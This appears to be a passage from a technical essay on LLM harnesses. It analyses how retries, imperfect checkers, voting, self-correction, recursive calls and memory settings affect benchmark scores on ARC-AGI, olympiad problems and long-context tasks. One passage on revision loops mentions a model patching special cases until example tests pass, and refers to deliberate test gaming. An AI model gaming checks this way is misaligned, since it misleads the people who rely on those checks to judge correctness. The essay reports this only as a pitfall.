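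Trying again doesn't help with this. If the attempts are independent, each one passes with probability *a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and a loop with *n* tries returns an answer with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. More tries raise that number, but *n* doesn't appear in the formula for whether the answer is right. On the harder task, the results look like this:

| Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
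|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 20.9% |
| 50 | 34.5% | 65.5% | under 0.1% |

Going from one try to 50 counts as a sevenfold improvement on a benchmark that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Someone who has to act on the answers might prefer the first row, where the system gives no answer most of the time.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about real checkers. With a perfect checker, a harness could keep sampling until it found a correct answer. But unit tests and model judges let some wrong answers through, and using more computation to generate samples doesn't help distinguish them from the right ones. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had more false positives on two standard coding benchmarks, as the formula predicts when *p* is low. This makes it harder to replace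 an expensive model with a cheap one and many retries.

The formula also shows how accurate a checker a task needs. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer (*t* = 1) and 95% of the answers it accepts must be right. It can then accept at most about 2.3% of wrong answers if the model succeeds 30% of the time, and less than 0.3% if the model succeeds 5% of the time.

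In practice, a harness runs on a mix of easy and hard tasks, so an answer accepted after many tries is less likely to be right than one accepted early. Suppose half the tasks have *p* = 0.3 and half have *p* = 0.05, with the same checker. Answers accepted on the first try are right 68% of the time. Answers first accepted on the tenth try are right 41% of the time, because most of the tasks remaining by then are hard. Poetiq's code can break ties by the number of tries a run needed, but this option is off in the released settings.

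ARC's example pairs are an imperfect checker too. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) points out that many rules fit the examples and then fail on the test input. Suppose the rule is to colour the largest shape red, and in all three examples the largest shape is also the leftmost. A program that colours the leftmost shape fits all three examples, so checking it against them again won't expose the mistake. But another run of the harness may have found the correct rule, and the two programs' outputs will differ if the largest shape in the test input isn't the leftmost. This is a good reason for Poetiq to group runs by their test outputs after checking them against the examples.

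A loop also can't help a model that never produces a correct answer, because when *p* is zero, every answer the checker accepts is wrong. ARC Prize similarly cautions that refinement still requires the base model to know the subject.

### What revision adds

The attempts so far have been independent, but a refinement loop shows the model what went wrong before it tries again. If that raises *p* from 5% to 30% on the second try, an answer accepted on that try is right 81% of the time instead of 34%. Useful feedback can improve both the chance of getting an answer and the chance that it's correct, while repeating independent attempts improves only the chance of getting one.

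Feedback can also make the checker weaker. A model that repeatedly sees the same three examples fail may add a special case for each until all three pass, without finding the rule. This raises *f* and can happen without deliberate gaming of the test, which is a separate problem.

The other risk is anchoring. A model that starts with a bad idea may spend all ten tries patching it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* warns about this for ARC in particular, where an early guess can easily mislead the model. Poetiq's separate runs offer some protection, since mistakes in one run aren't passed to the others.

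*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) proposes more precise feedback. Its harness records how the program derived its output as a tree of smaller conclusions and picks out the few that look suspicious. The model then repairs only the code that produced them, perhaps by changing one condition, instead of rewriting the whole program. This should protect the parts that already work, but it won't help much if the whole approach is wrong, because then there is no single faulty step to repair.

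Evolutionary methods keep many candidates at once, as Mind Evolution did with travel plans. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, did the same with Python functions and scored them on the example pairs. Some prompts asked the model to revise a single function, and others gave it several so it could combine their ideas.

Berman later replaced the Python programs with English instructions. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, copies of Grok 4 test each set of instructions by following it on the puzzle's examples. The system generates up to 40 sets per puzzle. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

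English can express rules that are awkward to write as code, but it makes the check less reliable. Python gives the same output every time, whereas a model can make mistakes when following instructions. A good set of instructions can fail on an example because the model misapplies it. Instructions that pass the examples can still produce a wrong answer on the test grid. Trelis writes that the approach wasn't possible with models weaker than Grok 4, which makes sense if the model has to carry out the instructions itself.

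Pang kept Python and added a library of programs that carries over between puzzles. The library starts empty, and the system saves promising programs to it and puts relevant ones in later prompts. Pang's repository, *arc_agi*, includes a library of 538 programs. Context7, a documentation site, lists the system's scores as 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, within a few points of the other approach.

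Imbue's later system, which Imbue ran with the same prompts on several models, also evolves code. It multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5, an open model, by 2.8, at $2.67 per puzzle. A score can only grow that much if it starts low, so this gain shouldn't be compared with that of a model that already solves most of the puzzles.

### Tests, proofs and judges

The best checkers are programs that test the actual requirement. The travel checker in the previous section counts days, so it never accepts a 19-day trip as a 16-day one. It can still accept a bad plan if the programmer forgot a rule.

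Test suites are weaker because they check a program on only some inputs, as the two tests of the median function did. But a failed example can be more useful to a model than being told only that its answer is wrong.

Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. *f* is practically zero for the statement as written, so a harness can retry any number of times without accumulating false proofs. The weak point is translating the problem into formal language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Writing a formal proof can also be harder than writing an ordinary one, which lowers *p* and means more tries.

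For many tasks, no program can check the answer, so the harness has to use a model as the judge. The judge's *t* and *f* are unknown and can change with the subject, the prompt and the model. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, it may also repeat the error that made the answer wrong.

A model judge can still be useful when better feedback is scarce. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested one called Arbiter, which judges a program, diagnoses what is wrong with it and produces a generator of inputs meant to break it. The generator is especially helpful because a harness can run the program on those inputs instead of relying only on the judge's opinion.

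On the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385.46 when it revised its programs with Arbiter's help, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. With feedback from the contest's official judge instead, it scored 334.6. Arbiter can't have been more accurate than the official judge, which decides the scores. But each query to the judge used up one of a limited number of submissions, and Arbiter's reviews used none. The result shows that less accurate feedback can be more useful than perfect feedback if the model can get it more often, at least for one model on six problems.

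### Models that correct themselves

Researchers were at first optimistic that models could check their own answers. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a single model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its output. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) saves feedback from failed attempts for use in later ones.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. On grade-school maths, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

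They also found that some earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop, which prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. This rule raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same maths problems from 75.9% to 84.3%, but it requires already having the correct answers, in which case the model isn't needed.

It isn't surprising that the stronger model lost ground on easy maths. Let *r* be the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Accuracy after the review is

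*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Review improves accuracy only if *r*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's starting accuracy, *r* is the chance that review corrects a wrong answer, and *b* is the chance that it spoils a right one. For a model that starts at 95.5%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is about 21, so review has to be more than about 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A prompt that tells the model to find problems makes this harder to achieve, because it encourages the model to find them in right answers too.

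The 2023 title no longer describes current models. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to make better second attempts. Before training, its accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Reasoning models now do something similar within a single reply. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes an example from Claude Opus 4.5, which found that a solution might not satisfy the puzzle's constraints and went back to look at the alternatives. A separate review call may therefore add nothing, since the model may already have done the same review before it answered.

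### The Olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025) make the best-known case for self-checking in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. International Mathematical Olympiad problems require written proofs, so the pipeline had no tests to run, and it didn't use a formal proof checker.

The model first writes a proof and is then called again to improve it. A separate call with a strict grader's prompt checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks support. The model revises the proof using this list, and the grading starts again. The harness accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, and gives up on an attempt if serious problems persist for ten rounds.

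The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. The baseline, which took the best of 32 answers from each model, earned 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the available points, respectively. This is a much fairer comparison than a single attempt, but it doesn't match the pipeline's computing budget. An early version of the work also gave the model a short hint about which method to try on two of the problems.

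Three differences could explain why self-checking worked here after failing in 2023. The models were much stronger, a full proof gives a grader more to examine than a short answer does, and low starting scores meant there were fewer good answers that revision could make worse. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

The five checks in a row probably matter as well, but they may help less than independent checks would, because the same model reads the same proof each time. Suppose one check accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Five independent checks would accept 59% of right proofs and one wrong proof in 100,000, so even at *p* = 0.05, almost every accepted proof would be right. But if 5% of wrong proofs contain a mistake that the model always misses, those proofs pass all five checks, and only about 38% of accepted proofs are right.

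## Many calls: voting, splitting and recursion

Voting is the simplest way to use many calls because it needs no checker. However, the calls can all make the same mistake, just as the Olympiad pipeline's five checks can all miss the same error.

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 and named it self-consistency. The model writes several chains of reasoning for one question, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. The harness then returns the most common final answer. This works for maths problems because correct chains all end at the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

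The gain is easy to calculate for a question with two possible answers. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if three, four or five votes are right, so

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.68, and at *p* = 0.4 it is 0.32. Voting moves accuracy further from one half. With 101 votes, the two figures become about 0.98 and 0.02.

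A perfect checker would pick the right answer from the same calls far more often than a vote would. At *p* = 0.4, at least one of five answers is right 92% of the time, but a vote discards the right answer whenever it is in the minority.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is the model's most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and scatters its errors over dozens of other answers, the right answer will usually win. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, that answer will win, given enough votes.

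### Why more votes can lower the score

Benchmarks contain questions of both kinds. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported that on such mixed sets, accuracy can rise over the first few calls and then fall as the harness makes more. The binomial formula explains how. Suppose half the questions are easy, with *p* = 0.8, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.4:

| Votes per question | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
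|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% |

By 11 votes, accuracy on the easy questions is almost at its maximum, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. A developer who saw an improvement from one vote to five might reasonably choose 101, and would get a worse result than with a single call. As the number of votes grows, the overall score approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one, which is 50% here.

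The same table shows the effect of correlated errors. A single call is right 60% of the time on average. If each vote independently had a 60% chance of being right on every question, five votes would give 68% accuracy, but the actual figure is 63%. In the extreme case, the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so accuracy stays at 60% however many votes are taken.

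Errors are correlated when a wrong answer on one attempt makes a wrong answer on the next more likely. Taking more samples from the same model and prompt won't fix that. Rewording the prompt or using a different model might, since either can remove the cause of the shared mistake.

### A vote at every step

Voting on a final answer helps little when a task has many dependent steps, because hardly any attempt gets all of them right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a harness that applies voting to each step separately.

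They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the full list of moves did well up to five or six disks, and then their success rate dropped to zero.

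We would expect some drop like this from the arithmetic. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without an error, and about a 1 in 10^4365 chance of getting through a million.

MAKER makes a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The harness keeps sampling replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then starts the next move from the position in that answer.

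The chance that this vote picks the right answer follows from a short argument. Assume that only two answers compete, and that each vote goes to the right one with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Now flip every vote in it. The flipped sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*, and has probability *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. That ratio is the same whatever *w* is, and every winning sequence has a flipped partner, so these are also the overall odds that the vote is right. As a probability,

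P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

For *p* = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead required, *k* | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all succeed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 4.1 |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote adds about one call per step and makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead to be just as reliable. This efficiency depends on the steps being small. If each sample covered 1,000 moves, only about one in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the harness would need an enormous number of samples before any correct answer got a second vote.

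For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and set *k* to 3. The model made an error on about one move in 1,000. At an error rate of exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing. The run finished with all 1,048,575 moves correct. Larger reasoning models were not much more accurate on single moves and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

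The formula assumes that votes are independent, and in the run they nearly were. In a preliminary test, the model attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the full puzzle. They were both wrong on many more when the harness accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had confused itself early on and kept repeating itself. MAKER discards replies that are over 750 tokens or have formatting errors, then samples again, which removed many of the double errors.

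One move, number 10,241, still needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some replies the model read a list from the wrong end. It took disk 14 for the top of a peg when the top was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies gave the same illegal move but put disk 13 in different positions in the updated list, so the harness counted them as two different answers. That probably helped the right answer get ahead. A few lines of code to check whether a move was legal would have rejected both, but the experiment was meant to test voting without such tools.

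### What the Hanoi task supplied

The prompt included a complete solution method. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the model had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. Each call therefore only had to read a position and apply one instruction.

The puzzle suits the method in other ways too. Its whole state fits in three short lists, so no call needs the history. Every step is about equally hard, and two answers either match exactly or don't. The right move for every position is known in advance, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the model's error rate and choose *k* before paying for a million calls. Someone using the method to review contracts would have none of these advantages and would have to invent the steps, decide when two differently worded answers count as the same vote,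 and guess at *p*.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having an insight from executing a plan, and say that the run tested only execution. They also acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the model also had to find the steps itself. Some calls split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine the results, while others voted on which split to use. GPT-4.1 mini scored 100% on multiplying five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that a model can find its own steps, though the steps for long multiplication must appear in its training data thousands of times.

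### Recursive language models

A recursive language model (RLM) is a harness, despite its name. It lets the model decide how to split the input, and it doesn't use voting on the answers for each piece. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab designed it for very long inputs, including ones that don't fit in the context window (*Recursive Language Models*, 2025).

Models tend to get less accurate as the prompt grows, even when it fits in the context window, which researchers call context rot. Alex Zhang described a related problem to Scientific American, in which a model that can do tasks A and B separately does worse when it gets both at once.

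An RLM works as follows:

1. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a running Python session. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and a short excerpt from the beginning.
2. The model writes code that searches the variable, prints parts of it or cuts it into pieces.
3. That code can also call a language model on any piece and save the reply in another variable.
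4. The harness runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever it printed.
5. The cycle repeats until the code puts an answer in a variable named `Final`, which the harness returns.

Suppose the input is a list of thousands of questions, and the task is to count how many of them ask about a place. The model might write something like this:

```
labels = []
for piece in split(input_text, lines=100):
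    labels += call_model("Label each question by type: " + piece)
Final = labels.count("place")
```

The language model labels 100 questions at a time, and Python counts the labels. Many agents can hand work to sub-agents, but they make only a few requests because they have to write out each one. A loop written by the model can make thousands of calls, and the model doesn't have to read all the replies.

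An RLM's depth is the number of levels of calls below the main model. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at depth 2, those calls can be RLMs themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5 as the main model, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini handling the calls below it:

| Method | Questions about code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
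|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The largest gain, on BrowseComp-Plus, is the least informative. The benchmark consists of research questions about 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5's context window holds 272,000, so direct prompting could only score zero. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored slightly higher than any of the RLMs once the documents were in a file. Moving the input out of the prompt seems to be enough to produce the gain on this benchmark.

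OOLONG is a better test of recursion. Its tasks resemble the counting example, and the input fits in the window. An RLM with no calls below it scored 8 points lower than direct prompting, because code alone can only match keywords to estimate what a question is about. With those calls, it scored 12 points higher than direct prompting. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the model has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition, direct prompting scored close to zero and each extra level of depth helped. The scores in the OOLONG-Pairs column reflect both missing and wrong pairs. With only 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks, differences of a few points could be chance.

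Costs were less predictable than with direct prompting. A typical OOLONG task cost $0.14 with direct prompting and $0.43 at depth 1. At depth 2, the average was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times the average.

More depth didn't help every model. The open model Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and once the lower calls had their own Python sessions, they could make the same errors.

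The quality of the split also matters. LongCoT-Mini consists of long problems made of interdependent parts, in five subjects. Putting GPT-5.2 in an RLM raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but the effect varied widely by subject. Chess rose from 36.6% to 93.0% and logic from 53.6% to 86.7%, while maths fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added hints about how to break the problems down, maths recovered to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0%, and the overall score rose to 65.6%. The model could evidently already solve many of the pieces, but without hints it often chose the wrong pieces or didn't split the problem at all.

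### Keeping each call familiar

*Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, July 2026) offers a general explanation of why splitting works. It argues that language models are poor at solving new problems by combining things they already know how to do, and that a good harness does the combining in code, so that each call resembles a problem the model can already handle. The paper describes such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning that their inputs fall within the range the model learned to deal with in training. In April 2026, *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) argued that current models are already capable enough for a large advance and that people use individual calls badly.

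In the counting example, a list ten times as long needs ten times as many passes through the loop, but each call still gets 100 questions. The main model's task hardly changes either, because it writes the same few lines of code. An ordinary agent, by contrast, adds every action and result to its prompt, so by the two-hundredth step the prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

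Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) published the full set of experiments in November, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They did this with the bare model and then inside several harnesses. The bare model often scored highest on the short tasks, but much of its improvement disappeared on the long ones. Inside an RLM, the model learned more slowly, but its scores on long tasks stayed close to its scores on short ones.

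Simpler harnesses without calls to other models also did well on tasks that a program could solve entirely, such as tracing paths through a graph. They fell behind on tasks like OOLONG, which require reading and understanding each piece.

In three other tests, the training and test tasks shared only the method of solving them. For example, the model was trained to find pieces of writing with a similar style and then tested on finding similar maths problems. The RLM did best on all three.

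This is good evidence for the argument, but only for models trained to use a harness. Without that training, the results are mixed. Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 on eight long-context benchmarks with direct prompting and 15.3 in an RLM, while the stronger Qwen3.8-27B rose from 30.5 to 46.1. One of the eight benchmarks has far too much text for any prompt, but without it the stronger model's average still rises from about 35 to 43. The weaker model scored low because it used the harness badly, not because it failed to use it. It made nearly 700 calls per task, compared with 87 for the stronger model.

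Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then trained Qwen3.8-27B to split tasks better, which raised its average in the RLM from 46.1 to 58.5 and cut the turns it needed to about a third. Much of the know-how came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which studied examples of each type of task, worked out a program that could solve it, and built practice problems around that program. People supplied MAKER's decomposition and LongCoT-Mini's hints, so in all three cases the biggest gains came after people or another model had worked out how to divide the problem.

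Another experiment in the same paper measures the effect Zhang described in the remark about tasks A and B. It took 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If the tasks didn't interfere with one another, the model should finish all four about 90% of the time (perhaps a little less, because the researchers picked tasks it was good at). It finished all four 55.2% of the time in one continuous session. A hint to start a fresh RLM for the remaining tasks after each success lowered this to 47.2%, but training the model to do so raised it to 77.5%. The same training on the original model lowered its result from 19.3% to 9.9%. Fresh context therefore helps a lot, but only if the model can hand over the remaining tasks properly.

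A harness that makes different tasks look alike could also lead the model to use the wrong method. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) uses two tasks to check for this. The first is to count the emails in a collection that have some property, such as containing a link. The harness can split the collection into pieces, count the matching emails in each, and add up the counts. The second is to count the different people who sent the emails. Adding is wrong here, because someone whose emails fall in two pieces gets counted twice.

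Hurley compared a model trained for the RLM with the original and found no sign that training made double-counting more common. But the experiment used only 13 pairs of tasks, and the main result moved from −0.08 to −0.46 when only the random seed changed, so Hurley considered it inconclusive. The second task still shows how the final answer can be wrong even when every call is easy and correct.

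### When a single direct call does better

*LongHarness Bench*, from September 2026, is a harder test of the July argument, because its problems don't divide neatly into independent pieces. It has four tasks:

- **Constraint search:** Find the five people, out of 160, who meet every condition in a query. The evidence is scattered over many documents.
- **Memo detection:** Find the 15 memos, out of 700, that contradict facts in other memos.
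- **Execution tracing:** Follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records, where each result determines what to look up next.
- **Program pairs:** Find the five pairs of programs, out of 200 programs, that behave identically.

An answer counts only if it is completely right. The inputs run to roughly 100,000 tokens or more, which the models can read in one call. GPT-5.6-sol scored as follows:

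| Task | Direct | RLM | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint search | 58% | 44% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| Memo detection | 44% | 92% | 10% | 100% | 6% |
| Execution tracing | 94% | 76% | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| Program pairs | 44% | 2% | 0% | 42% | 52% |

Every harness beat direct prompting on at least one task and lost to it on at least two. All the scores are even percentages, which suggests 50 problems per task, so OpenCode may have beaten direct prompting on execution tracing by a single problem. The differences on memo detection are far larger. The same model scored 44% with direct prompting, 10% in OpenCode and 100% in mini-swe-agent, although both harnesses are coding agents that work with files and a command line.

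The difference came from how the model used those tools. No memo is wrong on its own. One might say that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she works on Monday mornings, and a third that the algebra teacher works on Friday afternoon. The contradiction appears only when all three are combined. In mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a script that combined them and checked every claim, for $0.58 per problem. In OpenCode, it kept rereading the memos or sent overlapping batches to separate calls, for $3.11 per problem. The ReAct harness searched for memos with similar wording, which found related memos but often not the full chain of evidence.

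The RLM also did well on the memos, but at $7.23 per problem. On program pairs, it solved only 2% at $7.86 per problem, while a single direct call solved 44% at $0.78. The RLM used its calls to work out what each program was for, which is the sort of small, familiar job that Zhang and Khattab recommend. But the benchmark surrounds each real match with programs that do nearly the same thing, so sorting by purpose left large groups of candidates. The 200 programs form 19,900 possible pairs, and the RLM had used most of its effort before it got to the close comparisons.

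So each call must be familiar, and the model or the code must also be able to manage the final step left after the split. That step is a sum on OOLONG, but it is most of the problem on program pairs.

The benchmark doesn't refute the July argument, since none of the models tested had the special training that Zhang and Khattab's experiments relied on. It also doesn't test the RLM's main advantage, which is handling inputs too long to read directly. On 50 problems from OOLONG itself, the RLM raised GPT-5.6-sol's score from 64% to 78%. But mini-swe-agent scored 86% on the same problems and cost $0.22 per problem, compared with $3.70 for the RLM.

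*LongHarness Bench* concludes that weaker models tend to gain more from harnesses. Among the other four models, GLM-5.3 rose from an average of 9.5% with direct prompting to 42.5% in mini-swe-agent, and did at least as well there as with direct prompting on every task. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 15 points with its best harness, and GPT-5.6-sol gained 8. But Kimi-K2.6 scored zero with direct prompting and never got above 1.5% in any harness, and the small Qwen3-30B did worse in an RLM in the November experiments. Harnesses probably help most when a model is strong enough to run the harness well but not strong enough to solve the problem by reading it.

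A weaker model can also improve a lot and still be poor value. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest gain, from 0% to 38.5% in OpenCode, but cost $7.06 per problem. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 60% in a single call, for $0.82.

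## Memory and working models in interactive tasks

In the long-context problems, every memo and program was available from the start, so a model could reread anything it had missed. In a game, each board appears only after the player moves, and the next move replaces it. A model keeps nothing between calls, so at move 200 its only information about move 5 is what the harness puts in the prompt.

Forgetting greatly lowers scores on ARC-AGI-3. A system that takes twice as many actions as people do on a level, perhaps because it had to relearn what a button does, gets only a quarter of the marks for that level. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a run that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that later levels build on what a system learns in earlier ones, so a system that has forgotten those lessons struggles most on the later levels, which are worth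 the most points.

### One game, three kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 games are named with four-character codes because descriptive names might reveal the rules. In the game cd82, the player has a container and some paint, and the top-left corner of the screen shows a target picture. One action rotates the container and another dips it. To reproduce the picture, the player has to rotate the container the right way before dipping it.

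ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, follows Claude Opus 4.7 through the game cd82. By move 4 the model had worked out that one action rotated the container, and by move 6 it had seen another apply the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about sand or filling areas with colour. ARC Prize treated both as failures of the models. Two months later, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI put much of the blame for another model's low scores on the harness.

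That harness kept the moves, the boards and the model's brief notes, but after every action it discarded the private reasoning that had led to the move. It also used rolling truncation, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 board takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the prompt had room for about 42 boards. The board from move 4 of cd82 would be gone before move 50. The successful runs that *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded with other harnesses typically took more than 200 moves.

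Truncation can't explain why Opus 4.7 failed to combine two facts at move 6, though, because the whole game was still in the prompt. Losing its earlier reasoning may have contributed, or the model may have been too weak.

A model can get around some of this by writing notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a standard harness in which the model selects notes to carry forward through the game. For cd82, one line of about 60 characters might be enough to record the main lesson of the first six moves: "3 rotates, 5 dips. Turn first, then dip to match top left." But the model has to know what will matter later. If it believes the game is about sand, it will write notes about sand, and once the old boards are gone it has nothing to check them against.

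This is close to the harness that OpenAI criticised. ARC Prize's April prompt told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so they could have kept good notes then too, but newer models are better at it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra had developed its own shorthand, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned series of changes in a different game.

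OpenAI uses the third design in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the call for move 7 includes what the model worked out on moves 1 to 6 as well as the moves themselves. When the conversation gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. Developers can retain the reasoning in OpenAI's Responses API by passing the ID of the previous response. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game that OpenAI shows in a video with its post. No frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard for that game had got past the first level.

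Compaction also loses whatever the summary leaves out, so a detail that looked unimportant at move 30 can be missing at move 150. But unlike truncation, which discards the oldest content first, compaction can keep the rule from move 4 for the whole game.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the 25 public games. It scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which also cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The model probably needed fewer tokens because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before each move.

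For comparison, OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. That is far below 100% because the human baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it, while the average also includes people who got stuck.

OpenAI says this happens because it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that removes that reasoning puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. This fits Zhang and Khattab's argument in the previous section that a harness should keep each call close to what the model was trained on.

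The experiment has some weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own model on public games, and the post recommends OpenAI's Responses API to developers. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It did say that retained reasoning made the model think less before each action and follow more coherent strategies, and that compaction helped it hold on to what it had learned over longer runs.

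### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published a better test of the same idea. It ran a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games, using both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" that retains reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
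| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
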